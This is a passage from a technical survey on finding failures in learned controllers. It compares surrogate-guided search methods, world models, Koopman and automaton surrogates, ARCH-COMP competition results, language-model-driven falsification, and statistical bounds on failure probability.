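| Random conditions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best-scoring of many random conditions | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| INDAGO with hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO with a genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Repeating failures from the log | 31 | 1 | 13 |

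The classifier helps, since every method that uses it beats random testing in parking and driving. But in parking, repeating old failures worked best, and it needs no surrogate, so a tester should try it first.

Replaying old failures helps little if the controller has since learned to handle them. To study this case, Biagiola and Tonella trained new controllers in easier environments, where replaying old failures produced only one or two per 100 tests. The logs for parking and driving now contained fewer than 20 usable failures each, so the researchers also trained a surrogate to predict a continuous value similar to the safety margin ρ(e), such as how close the humanoid came to falling. A search using this surrogate found 12 failures for the humanoid and 10 for driving, compared with 3 each for the pass-or-fail classifier.

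In the parking task, both surrogates found 3 failures. The continuous value was episode length, which is also high when a car starts far from its parking space. Near misses are therefore useful training data when failures are scarce, as long as the recorded number measures closeness to failure.

### Stale labels

A stale label is a recorded outcome that no longer applies to the final controller. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran 4,547 parking conditions from a training log with the final controller to measure how common stale labels are. The outcome changed in 91 cases, and the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%.

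Only 2% of the labels were wrong, mainly because the controller passes under almost all the conditions. The two rates imply about 116 failures in the log and about 65 for the final controller. Since 71 conditions changed from failure to pass, roughly 60% of the recorded failures were out of date. The other 20 wrong labels were for conditions that changed from pass to failure, so almost a third of the final controller's failures were logged as passes.

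Such errors distort any evaluation that treats the log as the truth. A perfect predictor of the final controller would flag the 65 current failures, but the log records only 45 of them as failures. Measured against the log, the predictor's precision would be 69% and its recall 39%. A classifier that reproduced the log exactly would score 100% on both measures, although only 39% of the failures it predicted would be real.

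INDAGO's precision and recall have this weakness because they come from logged outcomes, so they measure how well the classifiers predict what happened in training. Biagiola and Tonella removed only the first 5% of episodes, so the test data included most of the early ones. The failure counts in the table above are more reliable because every test there used the final controller.

Stale labels can make a controller look better or worse than it is. In the driving task, 227 conditions changed from failure to pass and 291 changed from pass to failure, which raised the failure rate from 11.5% to 12.8%. For the humanoid, 845 of 10,658 outcomes changed, and the failure rate fell from 7.0% to 6.6%.

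Some of these changes may be due to chance. The humanoid and driving simulators can give different outcomes under the same conditions, so Biagiola and Tonella ran each test ten times and counted a failure only if more than half the runs failed. Xu and colleagues ran each condition once, so they cannot tell whether a different outcome came from a change in the controller or from chance.

### Many failures or different failures

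Many failures can come from the same weakness. To check for this, Biagiola and Tonella grouped failed runs with similar trajectories and calculated how evenly the failures were spread across the groups. Their measure is 0% if all failures fall into one group and 100% if every group has the same number. In driving, the genetic algorithm's 42 failures scored 13%, while hill climbing's 11 failures scored 87%. An engineer fixing the controller would probably learn more from hill climbing's failures.

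*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) introduces INDAGO-Nexus, which gives each candidate test two scores: the classifier's predicted chance of failure and the distance of the test's conditions from those of earlier selected tests. Usually no candidate is best on both, so the algorithm keeps those that no other candidate beats on one score without doing worse on the other. It can then select the best compromise, called the knee point, or the candidate with the highest predicted chance of failure.

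Bartlett and colleagues compared the knee-point version of INDAGO-Nexus with INDAGO's genetic algorithm in 50 runs, counting each group of similar trajectories as one unique failure. In parking, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 7 unique failures, compared with 5 for INDAGO, but fewer failures in total (10 versus 14.5). In driving, it found 5.5 unique failures, compared with 3, but the results varied widely, with the middle half of the runs spanning a range of 6. For the humanoid, both tools found one unique failure.

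The compromise clearly helped in parking, where choosing the candidate with the highest predicted chance of failure instead gave 7 failures of only 3 or 4 kinds. The compromise made no such difference in driving, where the same alternative found 6 kinds, slightly more than the knee point did. The advantage over INDAGO in driving must therefore come from something else in the search.

INDAGO-Nexus also found its first failure up to 67% sooner than INDAGO. However, INDAGO's times hardly varied between runs and were almost identical for parking and the humanoid. This suggests that a fixed time limit on each search determined INDAGO's times. If so, part of the gain comes from stopping earlier.

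The number of unique failures also depends on how finely the trajectories are grouped. Two crashes in the same bend may count as one failure or two, and similar trajectories may have different causes.

### DreamTest: imagining the whole episode

The classifiers above use only the conditions and the outcome of each episode, but many training programs also record every observation and action. DreamTest, a method from Xu and colleagues, uses these records to train a world model, a neural network that predicts how a situation develops from one step to the next. The model can then generate an episode under conditions that nobody has simulated.

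For the driving task, DreamTest turns the description of the track into a list of numbers that represents the starting situation. Part of this list is random, so the same track can lead to different imagined episodes. The model then predicts the controller's steering and throttle from the list. It has learned from the log to copy the controller's actions, so it doesn't run the real controller.

The model then calculates the next situation from the current one, the predicted action and the track description. It receives the description again at every step, so information about a bend is still available when the imagined car gets there. The network is recurrent, meaning each new list of numbers also carries information from earlier steps.

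At every step t, the model also predicts two chances. One is qₜ, the chance that the episode ends at this step if it has lasted this long. The other is fₜ, the chance that an episode ending here is a failure. DreamTest weights each failure prediction by the chance that the episode really ends at that step:

wₜ = qₜ·(1 − q₁)·(1 − q₂)·…·(1 − qₜ₋₁)

score = w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ + …

Suppose an imagined episode has three steps, with ending chances of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and failure chances of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The weights are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, so the score is 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.56. The weights are needed because the model learned to predict failure only from the last step of each recorded episode, so its failure predictions for a car in the middle of a drive are unreliable unless the drive is about to end. DreamTest imagines several episodes for each e and averages their scores.

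A direct classifier has to learn which combinations of 24 numbers lead to a crash, and it gets only one label per episode, pass or fail. The same episode gives the world model an example at every step of how the car responds to steering on a particular stretch of road. The world model can apply these examples to any track with a similar bend. But it predicts each step from its previous prediction, so errors accumulate.

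### How much the imagined episodes help

A classifier's precision and recall depend on its threshold, the score above which it predicts a failure. With a lower threshold, it catches more failures but raises more false alarms. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. The area is 1 if every failure scores higher than every non-failure, and it equals the failure rate if the scores are random.

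Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with five surrogates that use only the conditions, including INDAGO's classifier and a Gaussian process. The table gives the areas measured against the final controller's outcomes, with the standard deviation over ten ways of splitting the data:

| Task | Random ranking | Best other surrogate | DreamTest | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.014 | 0.061 ± 0.041 | 0.120 ± 0.063 | 97% |
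| Humanoid | 0.066 | 0.177 ± 0.023 | 0.198 ± 0.045 | 12% |
| Driving | 0.128 | 0.304 ± 0.030 | 0.422 ± 0.062 | 39% |

The 97% gain is on a low base. With an average precision of 12%, about seven out of eight predicted parking failures are false alarms, though this is still far better than random testing, which finds about one failure in 70 tests. The humanoid result is not statistically significant. Using the old labels in the log would have given gains of 111%, 18% and 49%, so stale labels inflate DreamTest's lead but do not account for all of it.

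DreamTest also had the highest average area on five sets of conditions outside the usual range, such as roads with sharper bends. In parking, its area was 0.203 for starting positions outside the training range, compared with 0.083 for the best alternative. For parking spaces never used as goals in training, the areas were 0.067 and 0.058, a small difference that may be due to chance.

A better ranking should lead to more failures found per simulation. Each method proposed 50 tests, and Xu and colleagues counted only novel failures, which don't match any failure in the log. In parking, the best version of DreamTest found 14.5 novel failures and the best of the other surrogates found 11.2, a gain of 29%. In driving, the counts were 12.2 and 6.8, a gain of 79%. On the humanoid, they were 21.5 and 17.6, a gain of 22%, but this difference is again not significant. Random testing found fewer than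 one failure in parking and driving, and at most four on the humanoid.

These totals come from averaging the scores of ten separately trained models. Averaging also helps simple classifiers. On parking, ten averaged copies of INDAGO's classifier found 11.2 novel failures, while a single DreamTest model found 10.2. On the humanoid, the averaged classifiers found 17.6 and the single DreamTest model found 12.7. A tester with little computing time may therefore do better to average several classifiers than to train one world model. Training takes less than 10 minutes for the classifier and between 20 minutes and an hour for a world model.

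The gains are also calculated from the best of up to three search methods on each side, and a tester doesn't know beforehand which will be best. On driving, DreamTest worked well when it ranked 3,000 random tracks, but with a genetic algorithm it found only 3.8 novel failures. Two of the simpler surrogates found more. The genetic search started from recorded failures, and 33.0 of the 36.8 failures it found were exact repeats of them. Xu and colleagues suggest that an accurate surrogate keeps the search close to a known failure, while a less accurate one makes errors that help the search move away.

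The same kind of search found INDAGO's 42 driving failures, and that count included repeats, so many may have been old failures. That would also explain why their trajectories were so similar. Even the count of novel failures uses a lenient standard, since a condition is treated as new if any of its numbers differs in the fourth decimal place.

### Which parts of the world model matter

Xu and colleagues removed parts of DreamTest to find where its advantage comes from. One version kept the trained world model but predicted failure directly from its representation of the conditions, without imagining an episode. Measured on the log's labels, the area fell from 0.393 to 0.177 for driving, below all five simpler surrogates, and from 0.156 to 0.121 for parking. For these tasks, imagining the episode therefore improves the prediction beyond what training on detailed records achieves alone.

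For the humanoid, the area fell only slightly, from 0.210 to 0.205. The conditions in that test describe the body's starting position and motion, which probably largely determine whether it falls. A world model helps most when the outcome depends on a long interaction between the controller and its surroundings.

Using the highest failure prediction in the episode, instead of weighting predictions by the chance of the episode ending, reduced the area for driving to 0.217. Imagining only one episode per track reduced it less, to 0.283.

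The imagined episodes are inaccurate. After 30 steps, their error was 32% smaller for parking than if the model had always predicted the average training trajectory, but only 9% smaller for the humanoid and 8% smaller for driving. In driving, the imagined car sometimes keeps going past the point where the real one crashed. This lowers the scores, but the tracks can still be ranked correctly, and the search depends only on the ranking. The simulator then checks every selected test.

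No single surrogate is likely to be best for every controller. Among the five simpler surrogates, INDAGO's neural network had the largest area on parking, while a polynomial model had the largest on the humanoid and driving. According to Xu and colleagues, a version of INDAGO-Nexus from May 2026 also found that the best surrogate depends on the task. The evidence for DreamTest comes from the same three tasks. The method also needs a log with every step, which a tester who receives only a finished controller does not have.

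### Retraining makes the surrogate out of date

Biagiola and Tonella continued training their controllers under the failure conditions each method had found, and the controllers learned to complete the task under all of them. The tests were therefore possible to pass, so the failures were real weaknesses in the controllers. This result doesn't show how the retrained controllers perform under other conditions.

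Improving one kind of behaviour can make another worse. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to steer a ship to a goal while giving way to another ship. During training, they repeatedly searched for movements of the other ship that made the current controller break the traffic rules, and used these situations as training episodes. They searched with methods such as CMA-ES and simulated annealing, without a surrogate.

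In randomly generated situations, controllers trained this way followed the rules in about 90% of the encounters where a rule applied, compared with 78% for ordinary training. But they reached the goal in only about 45% of episodes, compared with 75% for ordinary training. When Müller and colleagues tested them on 10,000 situations produced by the searches during training, they still broke the rules in more than a quarter of the relevant encounters.

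Müller and colleagues limit the size of the training collection and replace the oldest situations with new ones. The search also has to restart after each update, because the current controller may handle a situation in which an earlier one failed.

A surrogate goes out of date for the same reason. Retraining changes the network's weights, which can change ρ(e) under any conditions, including those where the controller used to pass. Suppose an engineer retrains the braking controller on dry roads until it no longer releases the brake, but the retrained controller now starts braking slightly later on all roads. A classifier trained on the old log would still select dry roads for testing. It would also rate μ = 0.6 as safe because the old controller stopped there with a metre to spare, although the new one may not.

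The part of a world model that describes how the car responds to the brake would still be correct, and only the copied actions would be wrong. DreamTest learns both together, so it would need retraining too. Xu and colleagues plan to replace the copy with the real controller, which might make the model easier to reuse.

Retraining produces a new log, so fitting another classifier takes little extra work. But if most of the new episodes started from old counterexamples, the log contains little data on the rest of the range. Those counterexamples are also no longer a fair test, because the controller has been trained on them.

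## Models of the system's behaviour over time, and language models as testers

A tester who has no training log from which to build a world model like DreamTest's can instead fit a model of the system's behaviour to the test runs. Several falsification tools do this, mostly for tests whose inputs vary over time, such as the throttle and brake of the automatic-transmission car.

Like DreamTest, these tools learn from every step of a run. A 33-second run of the transmission car, recorded every 0.01 seconds, gives them about 3,300 examples of how the car responds to its pedals, whereas a Gaussian process over the conditions gets one number from the same run, ρ(e). The fitted model can predict the whole trajectory for new inputs, and the monitor can then compute a predicted margin from that trajectory.

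### ARIsTEO: a simple model, corrected after each false alarm

Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, introduced ARIsTEO for simulators that need hours per run. It runs the simulator once and fits an autoregressive model, which predicts the next output as a weighted sum of recent outputs and inputs. In the falsification competition, the model had this form:

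yₜ = a₁·yₜ₋₁ + a₂·yₜ₋₂ + b₁·uₜ₋₂ + b₂·uₜ₋₃

Here y is an output such as the speed, and u is an input such as the throttle, which acts after a delay of two samples. With one input and one output, the tool fits only four weights.

ARIsTEO then uses S-TaLiRo, an older falsification tool, to search for a failure on the fitted model, where a run takes almost no computation. When the model predicts a violation, ARIsTEO runs the same input on the real simulator. The search ends if the simulator confirms the violation. Otherwise, ARIsTEO uses the new run to refit the model and searches again.

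Menghi and colleagues report that ARIsTEO found 23.9% more violations than S-TaLiRo alone, in 31.3% less time. On two versions of an industrial model with three requirements, ARIsTEO found a violation in every case, after four hours on average, while S-TaLiRo found none within four hours.

### FReaK: a linear model that a solver can search exactly

*Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024) presents FReaK, which also fits a linear model but first describes the system by quantities that make its behaviour closer to linear. For example, if a car coasts against air resistance alone, its speed v falls at a rate proportional to v², which is nonlinear, but 1/v grows by the same amount every second. The Koopman approach replaces the state with a list of functions of the state, such as 1/v, and approximates the next value of each as a weighted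 sum of all their current values and the input.

Nobody knows the right functions for an unknown system, so FReaK uses up to 20 random ones, each a cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the state variables, and tunes the model automatically.

A reader can follow one cycle of FReaK by hand if the list contains a single quantity. Suppose a learned cruise controller should keep a car at 25 m/s on a downhill road. The tester chooses a slope between 0% and 6% for each of three 10-second stretches, and the speed must be below 30 m/s at the end of each stretch. Let xₖ be the amount by which the car's speed exceeds 25 m/s after stretch k, with x₀ = 0.

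FReaK first simulates random slopes, say 4%, 1% and 3%. The simulator returns x = 2.0, 1.5 and 2.25, so the highest speed is 27.25 m/s and the margin is 2.75. The model that fits these numbers is

xₖ₊₁ = 0.5·xₖ + 0.5·uₖ

where uₖ is the slope of the next stretch. FReaK then computes the reachable set, which contains every state the model can reach with permitted inputs. After the three stretches, x can be at most 3, 4.5 and 5.25. The limit corresponds to x = 5, so the model can break it only at the end of the third stretch.

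Next, a solver looks for the input with the lowest predicted margin. This problem is a mixed-integer linear program. Some of its unknowns, the slopes and speeds, are ordinary numbers. The others can only be 0 or 1, and they represent choices in the specification, such as which moment is the worst one. The solution is a constant slope of 6%, with a predicted speed of 30.25 m/s and a predicted margin of −0.25.

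FReaK runs these slopes on the real simulator. If the car reaches 30.1 m/s, the tester has a counterexample after two simulations. If it reaches only 29.6 m/s, perhaps because the network brakes harder on steep slopes, FReaK adds the run to its data, refits the model and starts the next cycle.

Unlike simulated annealing, the solver finds the lowest margin that the model allows. For a plain limit like this one, a linear model can always reach that margin with each input at its lowest or highest value. FReaK therefore often proposes extreme inputs, which helps when failures lie in a corner of the search space.

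The exact search can be slow. *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025) identifies the solver as the bottleneck, because its work can grow exponentially with the number of 0-or-1 variables. Specifications with nested time windows need many of these variables.

A newer method uses a nonlinear surrogate model. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, train a neural network to predict how fast each quantity changes, and build any known physics into the network. They convert the network into explicit formulas and use optimal control to compute the input with the lowest safety margin. They then check the result on the real simulator, as the other tools do.

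### FalCAuN and FlexiFal: automata and decision trees

*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) introduced FalCAuN, which replaces the continuous system with a finite machine. For the transmission car, it allows throttle values of 0, 50 and 100 and brake values of 0 and 325, and sets new values every two seconds. It also reduces each output to a range, such as a speed above or below 120.

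FalCAuN learns a Mealy machine from test runs. A Mealy machine is a list of states with a rule that gives the next state and the output for each state and input. Six pedal combinations at ten points in time make about 60 million possible input signals, but the machine needs far fewer states because many signals lead to the same situation. A program called a model checker searches all paths through the machine for one that violates the specification. FalCAuN then tries that path on the simulator and corrects the machine if the prediction was wrong. It can reuse the same machine for other specifications.

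This method leaves out some of what happens between the two-second points, so behaviour that counts as a violation in the machine's coarse time may not violate the original specification.

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) presents FlexiFal. One of its two versions trains a neural network to imitate the system, then searches that network with algorithms designed to find inputs that make neural networks fail. If an input found this way does not make the real system fail, FlexiFal adds a constraint that excludes it.

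The other version, which took part in the competition, models the margin directly, as a Gaussian process does. It fits a decision tree, which predicts the margin through a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. One branch might cover tests with throttle above 60 during the first five seconds and brake below 40, and predict a margin of −0.3. FlexiFal draws new tests from a branch with a negative predicted margin or, if there is none, from the branch whose margin is closest to zero. An engineer can read the branch as a description of when the system fails, which is harder to get from the other surrogates.

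### How the competition works

The yearly falsification competition, ARCH-COMP, is the main source of comparable results for these tools. Each tool makes ten attempts at a specification, and the competition reports how many succeed and the average number of simulations the successful attempts used. Failed attempts can use all 1,500 permitted simulations, but they aren't counted in the average.

Participants run their tools on their own computers and submit their results, along with the inputs they found. One of the organizers checks these inputs with a separate program. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes several cases in which the program's results differed from the participants'. For example, the program rejected some results for a neural-network benchmark, but manual inspection confirmed them.

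In one part of the competition, participants choose the shape of the inputs, such as smooth curves through a few points, while in the other they must use steps of a prescribed length. The next table gives results from 2025 for freely chosen inputs, except for FlexiFal, which supports only steps and whose results come from the part with prescribed steps. Each entry shows the number of successful attempts out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets. A dash means that the tool has no result.

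| Specification | Random | ARIsTEO | FalCAuN | FlexiFal | ConBO | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: car's speed limit | 0 | 0 | 10 (448) | – | 0 | 10 (4.8) |
| AT51: stay in first gear | 1 (923) | 0 | – | 10 (77.5) | 0 | 10 (8.7) |
| AT54: stay in fourth gear | 3 (932) | 8 (577) | – | 10 (102.5) | 6 (1,008) | 10 (2.4) |
| CC5: gaps between five cars | 10 (28.5) | 10 (31.4) | – | 10 (450) | 10 (42.3) | 10 (48.2) |
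| NN: magnet | 10 (38.6) | 4 (49.8) | – | – | 10 (367) | 10 (2.0) |
| NNβ: magnet, wider tolerance | – | 0 | – | – | 0 | 10 (30.9) |
| NNx: magnet, narrow input range | – | 0 | – | – | 0 | 10 (192) |
| SC: steam condenser | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 10 (45.1) |

In every attempt, FReaK falsified all 21 specifications for which it has results in this part. It had the lowest average on all of them except CC5, where random sampling was the fastest.

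FReaK's lead depends on the shape of the inputs. With prescribed steps, it needed an average of 534 simulations for NNβ and 103 for AT54. Random sampling needed only 48 for AT54. On another specification for the five cars, FReaK succeeded in seven attempts, with a reported average of 1,724 simulations. The competition's limit is 1,500, so at least that figure doesn't follow its rules.

Some of the other counts are also less comparable than they look. FlexiFal's developers chose the number of initial simulations for each benchmark by trial and error, and its averages don't include those trials. ConBO, the Bayesian method for joint requirements, had 1,500 simulations in total for all of a system's specifications. FalCAuN's average and median for AT1 are both 448, which suggests it did the same thing in all ten attempts.

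FReaK did not take part in 2026. Khandait and colleagues list two new tools that year. CRLFal trains a reinforcement-learning agent to produce failing inputs, and GLLMPro prompts the language model GPT-5 for them. No tool falsified SC in 2026.

### The specifications that involve a neural network

Only the specifications NN, NNβ, NNx and SC involve a neural-network controller. The transmission, the five cars and the F-16 use conventional control rules, so results on them are weaker evidence about learned controllers. The four specifications also cover only two networks, one that holds a magnet in the air at a target position the tester can vary and one that controls the steam condenser.

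NN requires the magnet to settle after each disturbance. If the magnet's distance from the target exceeds 0.005 plus 3% of the target value, it must return to within that distance in at most two seconds and stay there for one second. NNβ raises the 3% to 4%, which makes violations rarer. NNx restricts the target to values between 1.95 and 2.05 and sets limits on the magnet's path during the first three seconds.

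On NN, ARIsTEO succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts in 2025 and 3 of 10 in 2026, while random sampling succeeded in all 10. ARIsTEO's model, a weighted sum with a few terms, probably describes the network's reactions so badly that it directs the search to the wrong inputs. But the same model can help with prescribed steps, where ARIsTEO needed 96 simulations on NN in 2025 and random sampling needed 277.

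FReaK was the only tool in the competition to succeed on SC, and the only one to succeed on NNx when inputs could be chosen freely. The best evidence that a model of behaviour helps with learned controllers therefore comes from one tool in one year, on two small systems.

### LLM-Falsifier: a language model chooses the tests

LLM-Falsifier, from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, uses a language model instead of a fitted surrogate to choose inputs. The language model receives a description of the problem and proposes one input. The simulator runs it, the monitor computes the margin, and the program adds the result to the description for the next proposal. This continues until the margin is negative or the program has run 100 simulations.

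The description contains the name and range of each input, the specification as a formula, and the ten most recent tests. For each test, it gives the input, the margin, the output at the times of the control points, and the critical time, which is the moment that determined the margin. If an input almost makes the car exceed its speed limit, the entry for that moment would be "speed 119.6 at 20 seconds".

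Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared LLM-Falsifier with the 2025 competition results, ranking tools by number of successful attempts and then by average number of simulations. Using the model GPT-5 mini, LLM-Falsifier ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 specifications. On six specifications, its first simulation was a counterexample in all ten attempts.

Three of those six were easy, since random sampling needs fewer than 16 simulations on average. The other three are AT1, NNx and the F-16. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues consider such a result nearly impossible for a purely numerical method, because it has no information before its first test. But FReaK also averages 1.0 on the F-16, even though they describe its first simulation as random. ConBO needed 123 simulations there, so it is hard to believe that FReaK's first test succeeded by luck ten times in a row. Either that test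 was not random or FReaK's count leaves it out.

On the neural-network specifications, the results were much weaker:

| Specification | Successful attempts | Average simulations |
|---|---|---|
| NNx | 10 | 1.0 |
| NN | 1 | 97 |
| NNβ | 0 | – |
| SC | 0 | – |

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues set a limit of 100 simulations to save money, but this limit doesn't explain the result on NN. Random sampling finds a counterexample there after 38.6 simulations on average, so it should succeed within 100 in about 93% of attempts. The language model therefore did worse than random sampling, unless the random tests used easier input shapes.

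The limit on simulations may matter more for NNβ. GLLMPro, which was allowed 1,500 simulations, falsified NNβ in all ten attempts. This shows that language models can find the network's failures, though GLLMPro needed 170 simulations on average. It also used prescribed steps and a larger model, so this result is not directly comparable with the previous one. The next best tool in that part of the 2026 competition succeeded in five of ten attempts, after 809 simulations on average.

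Running fewer simulations doesn't always save time. On the transmission car, GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds per test, and a small open model took 4.4 seconds. If a simulation takes one second, thousands of random tests would take less time than a few dozen proposed by GPT-5 mini.

### What the names reveal

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also ran a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, with less information. In the barest version, the description contained only numbered inputs with their ranges, past tests and margins. The second version added the names and the specification, and the full version also included the outputs and the critical time. The table again gives successful attempts and average simulations:

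| Specification | Numbers only | With names and specification | Full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) |
| AT6b: speed limit at low engine speed | 5 (60.2) | 9 (50.7) | 10 (9.3) |
| CC3: gaps between five cars | 10 (14.7) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) |
| CC5: gaps between five cars | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 7 (29.0) |
| NNx | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) |
| NN, NNβ, SC | 0 | 0 | 0 |

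For AT1, the names of the inputs and output make almost the whole search unnecessary. Anyone who reads "throttle", "brake" and "speed" knows that full throttle and no braking make the car fastest. An open model wrote much the same in its reasoning: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." Nobody could have guessed that full throttle gives 120.2 rather than 119.6, so the size of the margin was unknown in advance, but it was clear which inputs would reduce it. Numerical tools receive the inputs as unlabelled numbers, so they have to use simulations to learn this.

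But names explain only part of the gap. Without them, GPT-5 nano still falsified AT1 in nine attempts, after 25 simulations on average, while random sampling and ConBO never did. It probably succeeded because it tries round and extreme numbers, and this failure lies in a corner of the ten-dimensional range. FalCAuN, which can choose only the ends or the middle of each range, also succeeded every time.

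NNx is an even clearer case. The model succeeded on its first test without being given names, a specification or earlier results, so it can't have reasoned about a magnet. Some default choice, such as the middle or the end of every range, must be a counterexample. The success is therefore evidence of where the failure lies, not of what language models understand.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the names from that of the specification, because the second version added both, along with an instruction to use them. A test with the formula but meaningless names would separate the two effects. Swapping the names of the throttle and the brake would show how much the model relies on the names.

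Names can also mislead. On CC5, the extra information reduced the number of successes from ten to five. CC5's requirement is a conditional rule about two gaps within nested time windows, and the obvious driving style may not violate it.

For a learned controller, signal names describe the task and the physics, but not the network's weaknesses. From "Ref" and "Pos", a tester can guess that large jumps of the target are difficult for the magnet, but not which sequence of jumps makes this network settle too slowly. None of the added information helped GPT-5 nano on NN, NNβ or SC. On this evidence, the safety margin of a learned controller is harder to know in advance than that of the transmission car.

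### Benchmarks that the model may have seen

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues don't discuss whether the language models had seen the benchmarks in training. It is quite possible, since the transmission benchmark dates from 2015 and the competition's reports and models are public. The reports also contain hints, because the developers of ATheNA describe in them the scores they wrote by hand after studying each system. Their score for AT1 favours high throttle and low braking, which is practically the solution.

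This hardly matters for AT1, since the solution follows from the names. It matters more for the general claim that language models find failures by reasoning. The published hint for AT51 is to start with a throttle near 35%, 0% and 50% while braking hard, but none of the three language models ever solved AT51, which is mild evidence against detailed recall.

New benchmarks would give a better answer. In 2025, the competition added five synthetic systems that a program generated, with signal names like "b". They exist only for prescribed steps, which LLM-Falsifier's evaluation leaves out.

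### When the margin is flat

AT51 and AT54 are difficult for a different reason. AT51 requires the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds each time it shifts into it, and AT54 requires the same for fourth gear. Gears are whole numbers, so the margin takes only a few values.

Suppose the monitor represents "in first gear" as a gear number below 1.5. The margin of this statement is 0.5 in first gear and −0.5 in second. A car that shifts down into first gear and leaves it after 20 seconds then has a margin of 0.5 for the whole rule. A car that leaves after 2.6 seconds has the same margin, although it nearly broke the rule. If the car leaves after 2.4 seconds, the margin is −0.5. The margin is flat up to the failure, which is called a plateau, so a Gaussian process fitted to ten margins of 0.5 can't indicate which of the ten tests came closest to failing.

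A plateau does little harm when failures are common. The same rule for second and third gear has the same plateaus, but random sampling finds a violation after an average of 4.1 simulations for second gear and 18.6 for third. With freely chosen inputs, only one attempt at random sampling found a violation for first gear (AT51), and only three did for fourth gear (AT54). For these two rules, ATheNA's developers ignored the margin and used only their own scores.

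GPT-5 mini falsified neither rule in any attempt, and the small open model falsified AT54 once. The description provided can leave out the relevant events because it lists the gear only at the control points, which are 8.3 seconds apart, and a 2.5-second stay in a gear can fall between two of them. It also omits vehicle speed and engine speed, because the rule mentions only the gear. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest explaining in the description how engine speed determines the gear.

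FReaK falsified both rules in every attempt, after 8.7 and 2.4 simulations on average. It fits its model to the recorded signals, so it learns from a run even if the margin hasn't changed. A linear model also predicts fractional gears such as 1.3, which gives the solver a slope to follow where the true margin is flat.

The shape of the inputs may explain these results as much as the model does. LLM-Falsifier and ConBO both used smooth curves through widely spaced points, which probably rarely make the car change gear twice in quick succession, and neither ever falsified AT51. With prescribed steps, random sampling always succeeded, falsifying AT51 after 20.5 simulations on average and AT54 after 47.9. FReaK then needed 17.7 and 103, and GLLMPro 36.4 and 161, so neither had a clear advantage over random sampling. Khandait and colleagues list both curves and steps in FReaK's set-up for 2025,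 but do not specify which it used for these rules.

A tester can also remove such a plateau by scoring a different quantity. If the score is the time spent in first gear minus 2.5 seconds, the three cars above score 17.5, 0.1 and −0.1, and any of the search methods can follow the falling score towards the failure.

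## Estimating how often the controller fails, and what it means to find no failure

A counterexample shows that a controller can fail, but not how often it will. The failure probability, written P, is the total probability that the distribution p(e) gives to conditions with a negative margin:

P = ∫ f(e)·p(e) de

where f(e) is 1 if ρ(e) is negative and 0 otherwise.

The fixed 35 m braking rule, for example, fails on roads with μ below about 0.58. If friction in some region follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.06, the car fails on about 1 road in 7,000. With a standard deviation of 0.05 it fails on 1 in 147,000, and with 0.07 on 1 in 1,100. Rare failures often lie in the tail of the distribution, where data are scarce, so a small error in p(e) can change P by a factor of 6 or 20.

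### Random tests, with and without failures

The simplest way to estimate P is to draw N conditions at random from p, run the tests and divide the number of failures by N. Its typical relative error is √((1 − P)/(P·N)). If P is 1 in 10,000, reducing the error to 10% takes about a million tests, of which about 100 fail. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the number of tests needed grows in proportion to 1/P. The simulated humanoid from the section on training records, which failed once in 110,000 episodes, would need about 11 million tests for the same error.

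If no test fails, the estimate of P is zero, but P itself may be higher. If P were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 passes in a row would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. After 1,000 independent tests without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that P is at most 0.3%. This confidence describes the procedure, in which a controller with a higher P would pass all 1,000 tests less than 5% of the time. For N tests without a failure, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N.

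| Failure probability | Tests without failure to rule out a higher value (95% confidence) | Tests to estimate it within about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |

This bound makes no assumption about how ρ(e) behaves between tests, so it holds even if the margin jumps. A thousand tests give the same bound whether they vary one condition or a hundred. But the bound still allows some failures. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a car that brakes hard ten times a day would fail about once a month.

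Random tests can easily miss rare failures. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two learned sampling methods found failures in a commercial autonomous trucking system, while plain random testing found none. Arief and colleagues cite a rate of about 1.5 accidents per 100 million miles for human drivers, which fits fatal accidents rather than all accidents. A self-driving car would have to drive 200 million miles without such an accident before we could say with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher.

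### Why a surrogate's tests don't support this bound

The bound assumes that every test is drawn independently from p, but tests chosen using a surrogate model depend on earlier results and don't reflect how common the conditions are.

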